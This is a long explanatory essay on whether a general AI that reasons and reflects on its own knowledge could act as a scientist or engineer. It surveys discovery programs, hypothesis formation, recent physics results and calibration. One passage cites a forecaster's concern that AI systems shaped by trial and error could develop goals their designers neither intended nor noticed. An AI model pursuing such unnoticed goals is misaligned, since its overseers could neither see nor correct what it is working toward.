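# Whether an AGI that reasons and reflects on its own knowledge can act as an artificial scientist and engineer

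## The claim and the parts it rests on

An artificial scientist is a computer system that forms hypotheses, tests them, interprets the results and revises its beliefs. An artificial engineer turns a requirement into a design that works when built. Programs that do parts of a scientist's job have existed since the 1960s, each made for one narrow field. A broader claim concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as a capable person. According to this claim, an AGI that can reason abstractly, examine its own knowledge, look things up and run software already has what discovery and design require, so nobody would have to build one specially for science.

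As an argument, the claim runs like this:

1. Discovery consists of operations that one can name: recalling existing knowledge, abstracting from cases, conjecturing, deducing consequences, testing them and revising beliefs.
2. A general reasoner can perform these operations.
3. Self-reflection, the use of information about its own knowledge, reasoning and errors, lets the reasoner find its gaps and correct its mistakes.
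4. Reference works and software supply what reasoning alone lacks: facts, exact calculation and contact with the world.
5. So a system with these abilities can do science and engineering.

Premise 1 is about science, and a philosopher could reject it without knowing anything about computers. Premises 2 and 3 are about the machine, and premise 4 is about what people connect it to. Engineering appears only in the conclusion, and the argument reaches it only by treating a design as a kind of hypothesis (for example, that a valve will hold at a given pressure) that calculation, simulation and a prototype can test.

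### The terms

Definitions of AGI differ in ways that matter to the argument. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a system that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper scores systems on ten equally weighted components from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists developed from a century of test results. The components include general knowledge, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory and storing long-term memories. As of October 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its successor GPT-5 scored 57%, and both scored zero on storing long-term memories.

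The test deliberately leaves out motor skill and touch, and it measures abilities common among educated people rather than a specialist's know-how. A system could therefore score 100% while knowing no more about crystal growth than an educated layman. It would have to learn the specialty as a doctoral student does, so the zero for storing new memories is a problem for the claim. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also points out that the definition excludes autonomous agency and does not state whether performance under a person's prompting is enough.

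Most current candidates for the scientist's role are built around a language model, a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict the next word. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and to reason. In *Artificial Scientific Discovery*, Norelli (2023) calls the idea of next-word prediction "trivial but incredibly effective".

A language model on its own only returns output. Developers turn it into an agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps, by running it in a loop. A program gives the model a goal, carries out the action the model proposes, adds the result to the record and prompts the model for the next action. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the tools and the code that joins them to the model "scaffolding". The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says an agent does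 all this with little to no human oversight, so its definition already includes a degree of autonomy.

An agent uses a tool when it calls on something outside the model. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 such tools, sorts them by whether they permit perception, reasoning or action. In a laboratory, reading a database would be perception, running a statistics package would be reasoning, and commanding a pipetting robot would be action. The study also separates narrow tools from general ones, such as those that control a web browser or run arbitrary code, which allow a far larger range of actions.

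A verifier is anything that checks a proposed answer, such as a proof checker, a test suite, a simulator or an experiment. Verifiers differ in speed and in how conclusive their results are. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares mathematics with the search for new materials. A proof assistant accepts a proof or returns a detailed error within seconds. A density functional theory calculation, which estimates a material's properties from quantum mechanics, takes hours and gives only a proxy for whether the material is stable. Trying to make the material can take months, and someone must then interpret the result before it counts as evidence.

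### The discovery loop

In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, Ross King (2026) describes science as a loop. A scientist asks a question based on what is known, proposes a hypothesis to answer it, tests the hypothesis with an experiment, and uses the observations to update what is known.

A group looking for a solid electrolyte, the material that lithium ions would travel through in a battery without liquid, might start with published conductivities and its own records. A new ceramic seems to conduct far better than related ones. One hypothesis is that the crystal lets ions through easily, and another is that the shape of the sample distorted the measurement. A pellet of another thickness should give the same conductivity if the crystal is responsible, and a different one if the shape is. So the group cuts a second pellet and measures it.

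The last step is revision. King wants an artificial scientist to hold its hypotheses with probabilities and to revise them by Bayes' theorem, which for two rival hypotheses takes the form

odds after the result = odds before × (probability of the result under hypothesis A ÷ its probability under hypothesis B).

Suppose the group starts at even odds and thinks an unchanged reading is 90% likely if the crystal conducts well and 30% likely if the first figure was an artefact. An unchanged reading then moves the odds to 3 to 1 that the crystal conducts well, a probability of 75%. If the reading were equally likely under both hypotheses, the fraction would be 1 and the group would learn nothing from the experiment. This is why King asks for experiments whose possible outcomes have very different probabilities under the competing hypotheses.

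Each step can fail. A hypothesis may read well but make no scientific sense, a simulation may implement the wrong model, a robot may receive the right command but drop the sample, and a statistical analysis may be correct but address the wrong question. In King's view, any break in the loop makes the system a tool again. He uses the loop to distinguish four classes of system.

| Class | What the system does | Example |
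|---|---|---|
| AI scientific assistant | Supports one or more activities under close human direction | Literature search, data analysis |
| Agentic scientific system | Plans and carries out computational research in many steps; need not touch the physical world | The AI Scientist |
| Self-driving laboratory | Chooses, runs and analyses physical experiments within a defined domain | A-Lab, which synthesises inorganic materials |
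| Artificial scientist (King writes "AI Scientist") | Joins knowledge, hypotheses, experiments, interpretation and revision, with a stated degree of autonomy | The robot scientist Adam |

The classes overlap. A self-driving laboratory differs from an artificial scientist mainly because it can work without explanations. For example, it may find the temperature that gives the highest yield without producing any reason for the result. A pure predictor such as AlphaFold, which computes a protein's structure from its sequence, covers even less of the loop, because people choose the question, the inputs and the measure of success. King has spent decades on the project and is optimistic about it, but judges that no existing system matches the breadth, depth and open-ended autonomy of a first-rate human scientist.

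The names are easy to confuse. The AI Scientist is a program that the company Sakana AI first published in 2024. *A Survey of AI Scientists* (2025) describes a first version that selects topics in machine learning, writes code and drafts papers, and a second that explores several hypotheses in parallel. King classifies the program as an agentic system, which in his scheme is not yet an AI Scientist. Scientist AI is a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio for a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own.

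### Where the idea comes from

The earliest forerunner is DENDRAL, a Stanford program of the 1960s that inferred the structure of molecules from mass spectra by generating candidates and discarding those that did not fit. BACON later recovered the forms of known laws from tables of numbers, EURISKO searched for new concepts and rules of thumb, and Adam also ran physical experiments on yeast. All four worked in fields their makers had already formalized, and none was a general reasoner.

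In *The Artificial Scientist* (2021), Michael Timothy Bennett and Yoshihiro Maruyama try to define what building an artificial scientist requires and ask which school of AGI research could produce one. Logicists represent knowledge in explicit symbols and derive conclusions by rules. Emergentists expect intelligence to arise from many simple units working together, as in a neural network. Universalists begin with a mathematical definition of an ideal learner and try to approximate it. Bennett and Maruyama conclude that a unified or hybrid approach is necessary and find two theories that meet this requirement to some degree.

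King argues for a similar requirement five years later. People cannot write all relevant scientific knowledge into a symbolic system by hand. A purely neural system cannot guarantee that its deductions are valid or that its confidence is well founded, and a purely statistical one may predict without explaining. If this is right, the "general reasoner" of premise 2 is likely to have several parts, one of them a language model.

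Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wanted to estimate when AI would become "transformative", meaning powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, as the Industrial Revolution did. *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (Karnofsky, 2021) uses a Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement, or PASTA, as the threshold. PASTA is one or more AI systems that can essentially automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology.

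Karnofsky thinks something narrower than AGI would be enough, so his reasoning does not depend on the claim that general intelligence brings scientific ability with it. He argues that the supply of human minds limits innovation today, whereas PASTA systems could copy themselves and have ideas for better PASTA systems, which would have further ideas in turn. The word "all" in the definition of PASTA matters because people would remain the bottleneck if a system automated only nine-tenths of the work. The definition gives no figure for the speed-up, though Karnofsky plainly has a large one in mind. A later post in the series, *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, puts the chance of something close enough to PASTA at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

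### Where the objections strike

Critics of premise 1 argue that the list of operations is incomplete. Bisht and colleagues argue that choosing a problem is different in kind from solving one, because it requires judgements of significance, tractability and need that are hard to specify formally. King considers inventing concepts that no designer supplied a challenge that has remained unresolved since EURISKO. Norelli would add explanation to the list. He built a program that taught itself the board game Othello well enough to face a former world champion, but it could not explain what it had learned. He does not count what a machine learns as knowledge unless the machine can pass it on to people.

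The objection to premise 2 is that training gives language models the wrong tendencies for the work. According to Bisht and colleagues, the published literature that models learn from leaves out failed experiments and unwritten laboratory skills, and further training on human preferences shifts their hypotheses towards consensus.

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) present measurements against both premise 2 and premise 3. They ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains and classified the steps in the agents' records. In 68% of the records, the agent gathered a piece of evidence but did not use it. In 71% it never updated a belief, and it revised one after a refutation in only 26%. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS, the newest of them from September 2025, so the figures describe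 systems about a year old. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models tested, also labelled the steps.

Defenders of premise 3 can point to systems that make reflection a separate step. *Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection* (2026) presents DiscoPER, a program that forms hypotheses from data, tests them on held-out data, and periodically reviews its own claims for gaps and confounding factors. On benchmarks in ecology and causal discovery, it found more supported results, and more varied ones, than competing systems. The paper still calls for humans to scrutinize the program's findings. The improvement also comes from the whole system, so it does not show how much reflection contributed.

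One objection to premise 4 is that a library holds only what someone wrote down. Bisht and colleagues argue that retrieval changes which existing knowledge a model can reach without adding to it. Another objection is that physical verification is slow, and simulation can't replace it because no amount of simulation establishes that a material can exist.

Someone who grants all four premises can still doubt that the conclusion follows from them. King believes that machines can already perform the individual components of science and that the remaining problem is integrating them. His blueprint for an artificial scientist has thirteen components, several of which do little reasoning in the ordinary sense. These turn experimental designs into instrument instructions, control equipment, enforce permissions and record where each result came from. Errors also accumulate when parts are chained together.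 If ten steps each succeed 95% of the time, independently of one another, all ten succeed only about 60% of the time.

### Discovering, discovering unaided, discovering safely

Much disagreement over the claim comes from treating three questions as one: whether a machine can make discoveries, whether it can do so without help, and whether it can do so without causing harm. King asks researchers to report a system's autonomy separately from its capability and its risk. On his autonomy scale of 0 to 5, a level 3 system working on a question people have set may make an important discovery, while a level 5 system that sets its own questions may produce trivial or incorrect work.

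Bisht and colleagues deny that current agents can do natural science unaided, although their title looks like a broader denial that AI can discover anything. They accept that AI already works as a "co-scientist", with people still specifying the problem, operating the instruments, carrying out the experiment or interpreting the result. In one case they cite, AI proposed a drug candidate for dry age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease, after human researchers had specified the problem, provided the dataset and defined success. They do not dispute claims of autonomy in mathematics, where verifiers are fast, or call artificial scientists impossible.

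Safety is independent of both. An unimpressive system can damage equipment or create a hazard by sending a wrong command to a laboratory, and people may closely supervise a very capable one for safety or legal reasons. Karnofsky worries that systems shaped by trial and error could develop goals that their designers neither intended nor noticed. He also describes the danger of people using the technology, including devastating bioweapons, for their own purposes, even if the systems have no such goals.

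## Forming hypotheses and new concepts

The battery researchers in the last section started with two hypotheses, one about the crystal and one about the shape of the sample. Bayes' theorem divides belief between existing hypotheses but doesn't generate new ones, so a machine needs another way to generate them if it is to carry out the discovery loop.

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called such guessing abduction. Someone notices a surprising fact, sees that a certain hypothesis would make it unsurprising, and so has reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. By the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from its calculated path. An unseen planet further out would explain this, so Urbain Le Verrier calculated where the planet should be, and observers in Berlin found Neptune close to that spot. In 1859 he reasoned the same way about a small anomaly in Mercury's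 orbit and proposed a planet near the Sun. Astronomers searched for it for decades, but it does not exist.

Peirce held that abduction is the only form of inference that introduces a new idea. Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1958 that the hypothesis already appears in the premises of an abduction. Someone who reasons that a hidden planet would explain the facts has already thought of the hidden planet. Abduction therefore helps to judge a guess but does not explain where the guess came from. Peirce attributed guesses to instinct. People guess right far more often than they would by picking at random among all conceivable explanations, and he supposed that human minds have a natural tendency towards the truth because they developed in the world they are guessing about. A program needs a substitute for that instinct.

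### Discovery as search

In *Does Scientific Discovery Have a Logic?* (1973), Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, treated finding a hypothesis as a search. He disagreed with Karl Popper, who thought logic could govern the testing of ideas but that having them was a matter for psychology. In Simon's account, the possible hypotheses make up a space, certain operations lead from one to the next, and heuristics (rules of thumb) pick the more promising direction. A heuristic only has to work better than blind trial; it does not have to guarantee a result.

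BACON, which Simon built with Patrick Langley, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Żytkow, works this way. King values it less for the laws it recovered than for its computational account of part of the discovery process. Three of its heuristics are enough to reach Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun to the time it takes to go round:

- If a quantity has the same value in every case, propose that as a law.
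- If two quantities rise together, look at their ratio.
- If one quantity rises as another falls, look at their product.

In the table, D is the planet's average distance from the Sun, with the Earth's distance as the unit, and P is its period in years.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.606 | 0.621 | 0.998 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
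| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.438 | 2.280 | 1.000 |

D and P rise together, so the program divides D by P. D/P falls as D rises, so the program multiplies the two and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies these and gets D³/P², which is within about 0.2% of 1 for all three planets. The program then applies its rule for constant quantities and proposes the law.

Before the program started, people had chosen the two variables and left out the planets' brightness, colour and moons. With twenty variables instead of two, the program would have 190 pairs to compare at the first step. People had also supplied clean values for D, a planet's distance from the Sun, which nobody observes directly. Astronomers see a planet's direction, and calculating its distance from the Sun takes geometry and the Copernican assumption that the planets go round the Sun.

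David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter made this criticism in *High-Level Perception, Representation, and Analogy* (1992). They argued that the hard part of Kepler's work was finding the right way to represent the problem, and that BACON's makers had already done that part. A 1990 experiment by Yulin Qin and Simon partly supports both sides. They gave 14 people the two columns of planetary data without saying what the numbers stood for, and four found the law. So people can do this step by search, without any astronomy, but if four in 14 can do it, it probably didn't require Kepler's exceptional ability.

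Analogy is another old source of hypotheses. Darwin, for example, applied the idea of economic competition to living things. Programs that model analogy have run into the same difficulty. *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (Mitchell, 2021) describes the Structure-Mapping Engine, a program that matches the solar system with Rutherford's model of the atom. It receives both as logical statements, pairs relations that have the same name, such as "revolves around", and ranks the consistent sets of pairs. A person had to write those statements beforehand and decide which facts to represent as relations and which as attributes.

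Mitchell thinks people revise their view of a situation while they look for the match, rather than doing the two in separate stages. Copycat, a program she wrote with Hofstadter, works on puzzles that require this. In one, abc changes to abd, and the solver has to change xyz in the same way. Replacing the last letter with its successor fails, because z has none. One good answer is wyz. To reach it, the solver has to start from the other end of the string and use "predecessor" in place of "successor".

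Her 2021 verdict that no AI system was anywhere close to humanlike abstraction predates the current language models and is now out of date. Language models learn their concepts from text, so people no longer have to write logical statements for them or choose the columns for each problem. However, the concepts in the text are still ones that people already had.

### An ideal that no machine can run

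In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described what a hypothesis-former would do with unlimited time. A hypothesis, in his scheme, is a computer program, written in bits for some fixed general-purpose machine, that prints the data observed so far and then goes on to print a prediction. Every program that reproduces the data stays in play, with

weight = 2^(−length of the program in bits).

Each extra bit in a program's length halves its weight. Suppose two programs fit all the records, one 100 bits long and the other 110. The shorter one weighs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much, so its prediction dominates. If the next observation contradicts it, it drops out and the longer one takes over. This is Bayes' theorem with starting odds that quantify the old preference for simple hypotheses. Solomonoff later proved that the expected total error of these predictions stays below a fixed limit, however much data there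 is, as long as a computable process generates the data. The universalist school of AGI research starts from this result.

No computer can carry out the scheme. Adding up the weights requires knowing which programs print the data, and some programs run forever without printing anything further. Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can determine which programs will stop, so a machine has no reliable way to decide whether to keep waiting for a program or discard it. Running more programs for longer gives better approximations, but nobody can tell how far off they still are.

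Simplicity also depends on the programming language. Kepler's law is short in a language with instructions for powers and division, while a language whose basic instructions draw circles upon circles favours Ptolemy's astronomy. Switching languages changes a program's length by at most the length of a translator, so with endless data the difference stops mattering. But data are always finite, and a 300-bit translator can shift the odds between two hypotheses by a factor of 2³⁰⁰, about 10⁹⁰. In practice, the choice of language provides much of the guidance towards hypotheses that Peirce attributed to instinct.

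Solomonoff's scheme writes hypotheses in a general-purpose language, which can express every hypothesis a computer could work with. A small set of instructions can therefore be combined to express both Ptolemy's astronomy and general relativity, so a machine can form new concepts even if it only combines what it started with. A critic has to show that the machine could not find the right combination in any reasonable time. That objection is much more plausible, because there are about 10⁹⁰ strings of 300 bits.

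### Whether search can reach a new concept

The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity. People can combine familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, or explore a conceptual space, a structured style of thought that they usually pick up from their culture. In the most surprising cases, they transform the space so that they can think what they previously could not. Both of Le Verrier's planets were examples of exploration, since each added a body but kept Newton's laws. When Einstein accounted for Mercury's orbit in 1915, he transformed the space by replacing the force of gravity with a curved spacetime in which planets follow the straightest available paths. Searching for more Newtonian planets could not have produced this theory.

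The physicist David Deutsch, who laid the foundations of quantum computing, thinks machines lack the ability to explain. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls an explanation good if it is hard to vary while still accounting for the facts. The Greek myth that winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves for her daughter would work as well with another goddess and another grief. The explanation that the Earth's axis is tilted is harder to change, because it also implies that the south has summer while the north has winter. Infinitely many formulas fit any set of data, so in Deutsch's view extrapolating from data does not explain anything.

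In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' paths well. They then trained it a little further to output the force on a planet and searched for a formula that summarised its answers. The formulas they found made no physical sense and changed with the sample of solar systems, so they had not recovered Newton's law of gravitation. The network could predict orbits, as Kepler could, without anything like Newton's concept of force. However, it had learned only from orbits, so the result may not apply to a model that has read physics textbooks.

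In *Theory Is All You Need* (2024), Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg argue that a language model returns what its training text supports, and that before a breakthrough the text supports the wrong view. A model trained on everything written by 1633, the year of Galileo's trial, would, they say, have put the Earth at the centre. Around 1900, eminent scientists dismissed heavier-than-air flight, and the record of failed attempts supported them. The Wright brothers went ahead because they had a theory of what was missing. They divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, so they could see which experiments to run.

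Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, made a similar complaint in his essay *The Einstein AI Model* (2025). He wrote that developers are training excellent students who do well on hard questions with known answers, whereas Copernicus and Einstein questioned what everyone around them had learned. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed testing whether machines can do this by giving a model only what people knew in about 1911 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity. The test would be awkward to run because far less text survives from before 1911 than developers now use for training, a modern preface or footnote could leak the answer, and whoever writes the prompts already knows the theory and could steer the model towards it.

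### Replies to the objection

Einstein's step to general relativity looks more gradual when examined closely. The mathematics of curved spaces was sixty years old, his friend Marcel Grossmann pointed him to it, and the anomaly in Mercury's orbit was well known. Perhaps a transformation is a long series of combinations and small revisions that people later see as one act. If so, it requires no separate operation that machines lack, though they may still be unable to complete the whole series.

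Felin and Holweg's history can also be read another way. The Wrights measured the lift of some 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel, so they had better data than their critics as well as a better theory. Copernicus published his system in 1543, so a model trained on the texts available in 1633 would have encountered it. Even if the model assigned the system a low probability, it could have worked out the consequences and suggested an observation to check them, since a hypothesis can be tested without being believed. But the model would need some way to choose which of many unlikely ideas are worth testing, and on this point the objection keeps some force.

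The best evidence that mechanical search can yield new ideas comes from physics. Mario Krenn writes programs that design quantum experiments. In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (2026), he and the philosopher of science Heather Champion report that these programs have found set-ups that no human physicist could find, and that laboratories have built many of them. In 2017 the physicists discovered a new way to entangle photons by studying one of these designs. They usually need weeks to grasp the principle behind a design. They later wrote a program called Theseus that represents experiments as graphs and removes whatever is unnecessary, so a person can often see at once why the solution works and apply it elsewhere.

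Researchers cannot always understand the idea behind an AI's design. With Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari, Krenn used AI to design gravitational-wave detectors and got more than a dozen designs that are, at least in theory, more sensitive than those by human specialists. The physicists can verify the designs with separate software, but after half a year of analysis they still did not understand the underlying idea.

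Krenn and Champion borrow a criterion from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, who hold that scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory whose characteristic consequences they can recognise without exact calculation. By that standard, nobody yet understands the detectors, and neither does the search program, which only does exact calculation. For photon entanglement, the machine produced the design and people formed the concept afterwards. A defender of the claim would want the machine to do both, so Krenn and Champion call for an AI teacher that could explain such solutions to people. They had seen no practical effort to build one for science.

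Another question is whether a machine could deliberately aim at novelty. In IBM's Chef Watson experiment of 2013, a program rated a recipe as novel if adding it would greatly change the statistics of known recipes, used flavour data to estimate how pleasant it would taste, and searched for dishes that scored well on both. Chefs agreed that many of the results were new and good. Science also has measures of novelty, such as the number of bits needed to describe a new object in terms of the current model, but a page of random letters would score well on that measure. Science lacks a counterpart to the flavour data that would distinguish fruitful ideas from merely odd ones.

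### Ideas on paper and ideas carried out

The obvious substitute is to ask experts to rate ideas. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto did this in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). They asked 49 researchers who work on language technology to write one proposal each, and generated others on the same seven topics with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After a language model had rewritten all the proposals in a uniform style, 79 researchers scored them without knowing their origin. On a ten-point scale for novelty, the model's ideas averaged 5.64 and the experts' 4.84, a statistically significant difference. The experts' ideas may not have been their best, since most thought of them on the spot. Only about 200 of the 4,000 short ideas that the model generated on each topic were distinct.

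The model's lead disappeared once people carried out the ideas. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), the same team recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea from either the model or the experts. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper, which other researchers reviewed blind. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality, and on many measures the experts' ideas ended up scoring higher.

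Some ideas may seem novel only because reviewers fail to notice that they are borrowed. In *All That Glitters Is Not Novel* (2025), Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 machine-written research documents, and the experts judged that 24% paraphrased existing work or borrowed heavily from it. The models in these experiments are about two years old, so their scores no longer describe what systems can do. But the gap between how a proposal reads and how it turns out comes from the evaluation method, so it would also affect ratings of newer models' ideas. Even with more than 4,000 judgements of machine-made ideas from over a hundred research group leaders, Krenn and Champion still cannot explain what makes these raters find an idea interesting.

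The ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026 and described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), does not rely on human ratings. It consists of small games without instructions. The player has a handful of actions and must use them to find out what they do, what counts as winning and how to win. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so trying everything lowers it. People can solve all of the games, but the best score by a leading model at the release was 0.50%. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness, the common software it uses to compare models. Astra scored 99.9% the same day through another harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

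By autumn, such systems could work out the rules of an unfamiliar world, which a sceptic could still have doubted in spring. But the games in ARC-AGI-3 are easier to work out than nature, because a designer gave each one rules to find, the set of possible actions is small, and the game responds to every action at once. Boden distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history, and ARC-AGI-3 tests only for the first kind.

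### Hypotheses in physics

To find ideas that are new in history, one has to look at research. Early in 2026 Andrew Strominger, a physicist at Harvard, took a conjecture about gluons, the particles that bind the atomic nucleus, to OpenAI. According to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026), GPT-5.2 Pro proposed an answer, a more powerful in-house model proved it after running for 12 hours, and the physicists spent a week breaking down the solution and checking it by hand. Strominger said it had felt for a moment like working with a creative person. A sequel, OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026), describes a class of graviton interactions that can occur, although physicists had long assumed that they vanish. Wolf wants machines to question assumptions like this one, but here the physicists had started the questioning. Strominger had picked the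 gluon problem because people understood it well enough to state it clearly.

By October there was little doubt that AI could do the calculating part of research. According to the Russian news report *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each of which would take a leading expert nearly a day. The physicists who set the problems first marked several of its answers wrong, then found the errors in their own solutions. The problems called for known methods. Astra and every other model failed the same problem, which was to find the differential equation behind a given curve. This is the kind of task BACON did, although ambiguous wording made it harder.

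Nobody knows which ideas a theory of quantum gravity requires. Physicists can treat gravity as small quantum ripples on a fixed spacetime, but at high energies the calculations give infinities that physicists cannot remove. In September 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Deutsch whether a model that worked out quantum gravity and could explain its thinking would count as AGI. Deutsch answered, "I think it would, yes," as SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* reports.

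Fourteen months later, Chandrasekaran (2026), a physicist with posts at Stanford and OpenAI, published a candidate in *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*. He considers a causal diamond, the region of spacetime that can receive signals from one event and send signals to a later one. Paths of light form its boundary, where he can solve the equations that restrict the gravitational field. He then applies quantum rules to the data that remain free. Neighbouring diamonds fit together where their data match. He reports a finite result for the creation and annihilation of a pair of gravitons, where the usual expansion gives an infinity. He also derives the accepted formula for the entropy of black holes and recovers Einstein's equations in the limit where quantum effects are small.

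Chandrasekaran writes that he developed several of the calculations and proofs in exchanges with GPT-6 Astra over many months. These came to about 400 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, and OpenAI provided the computing. Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026) reports that in October he had described a way of working in which the scientist chooses the question, sets the physical hypotheses and judges which answers matter, while the agents calculate, explore alternatives and review arguments. If he kept to this division of labour, the abduction was his, and even a correct theory would be little evidence of whether a machine can do abduction.

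Physicists disagreed about the preprint within days. Jonathan Oppenheim of University College London gave the most specific criticism in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (Oppenheim, 2026). He writes that the classical part looks sound to him, but that the preprint "doesn't even come close" to a quantum theory of gravity. It calculates the entropy of black holes without counting their microscopic states. It takes the central symmetry of general relativity as an axiom without showing that a theory with that symmetry exists. Its argument for the classical limit relies on an operator that Chandrasekaran does not construct.

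Oppenheim also had a group of Claude agents list the known obstacles to this approach. They found 21 and judged that the preprint solves one, sidesteps seven, avoids six by assumption and does not mention the other seven. He had not checked every detail of their work, and, as Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* notes, he has a stake because he defends a rival theory. But his three objections concern particular steps, so specialists can check them against the text.

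Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, was harsher and less specific. In the comments on his *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, he called the preprint "worthless slop". Over a long career he had seen thousands of papers with similar claims about quantum gravity fail, and he saw no reason to spend time on one written by a machine. He was arguing from past failure rates, and a reader objected that the preprint's introduction explains its ideas clearly. But in *AI and Chiral Fermions*, Woit took a friendlier interest in a paper by the particle theorist Nathaniel Craig, who had proposed a strategy for a problem outside his usual field and let Astra lead the proof.

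Others were milder about the preprint. The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri said that it contains work that would once have taken years and now takes perhaps a few months, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony*. The same article quotes the astrophysicist Hontas Farmer, who found no testable hypothesis in the paper and thought it overlapped with published ideas. Days before the preprint appeared, she had argued in Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) that physicists already have sophisticated frameworks for quantum gravity but lack the experimental evidence to choose between them. An AI could add a better candidate without supplying that evidence.

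Nobody has written down what a solution to the theoretical part must satisfy. Vishnu Jejjala, a theoretical physicist in Johannesburg, says in Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim* that machine-made mathematics has a fixed target and a computer can check each line, whereas in quantum gravity someone still has to choose the right physical principles. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had raised the same doubt about the mathematics itself, writing in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026) that OpenAI's system might be a step towards AGI or a clever use of proof checking with no generality beyond it. Oppenheim wants researchers to publish the known obstacles to each approach to quantum gravity, so that the next candidate can be checked against them, whether a person or a machine produces it.

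## Reflecting on one's own knowledge

A machine can produce far more hypotheses than a laboratory can test. An artificial scientist therefore has to judge its own hypotheses before anyone spends money on them. According to premise 3 of the argument, it does this through self-reflection.

In *Reflective Artificial Intelligence*, Lewis and Sarkadi (2023) doubt that reflection has a single clear definition, because the word covers several related processes. Four abilities matter most for discovery:

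- Judging how likely an answer is to be right helps a system decide what to test first.
- Noticing what it does not know tells it when to look something up or run an experiment.
- Finding errors in its own reasoning saves experiments that could never have worked.
- Revising its own methods helps when the usual way of searching keeps failing.

Lewis and Sarkadi argued in 2023 that mainstream AI had no reflection, because the usual networks had no loop for examining their own processing. Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write many intermediate steps before answering. These models can at least go back over their steps, though they may do so badly.

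### Choosing which hypotheses to test

Calibration is the match between how confident a system is and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated system is 80% confident in each of 100 answers, about 80 of them are right.

Suppose a laboratory has 200 hypotheses, of which 20 are true, and can afford to test 20. If it chooses at random, it finds two true hypotheses on average. If it tests the 20 that a system is most confident in, and half of those are true, it finds ten.

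Calibration alone does not bring this gain. A system that gives every hypothesis 10% is perfectly calibrated, because 10% of them are true, but it is no help in choosing. The system also has to discriminate, which means giving more confidence to true hypotheses than to false ones. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures both qualities at once:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²,

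where the outcome is 1 for a true hypothesis and 0 for a false one. Lower is better, and a system that always answers 50% scores 0.25. The table compares three systems on the laboratory's 200 hypotheses.

| System | Confidence in its top 20 | Confidence in the other 180 | True hypotheses found in 20 tests | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives all the same confidence | 10% | 10% | 2 | 0.090 |
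| Discriminates and is calibrated | 50% | 5.6% | 10 | 0.072 |
| Discriminates but is overconfident | 99% | 60% | 10 | 0.363 |

The overconfident system finds as many true hypotheses as the calibrated one, because only the order matters for picking the top 20. But its probabilities imply that 108 of the remaining 180 hypotheses are true, when only ten are, so the laboratory would not know when to stop testing. The other two systems have similar scores, even though one finds five times as many true hypotheses, because most of the hypotheses are false and both systems give those a low probability.

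### How well models judge their own answers

*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) found that the probabilities the early language models T5, BART and GPT-2 gave to their answers were a poor guide to whether the answers were right.

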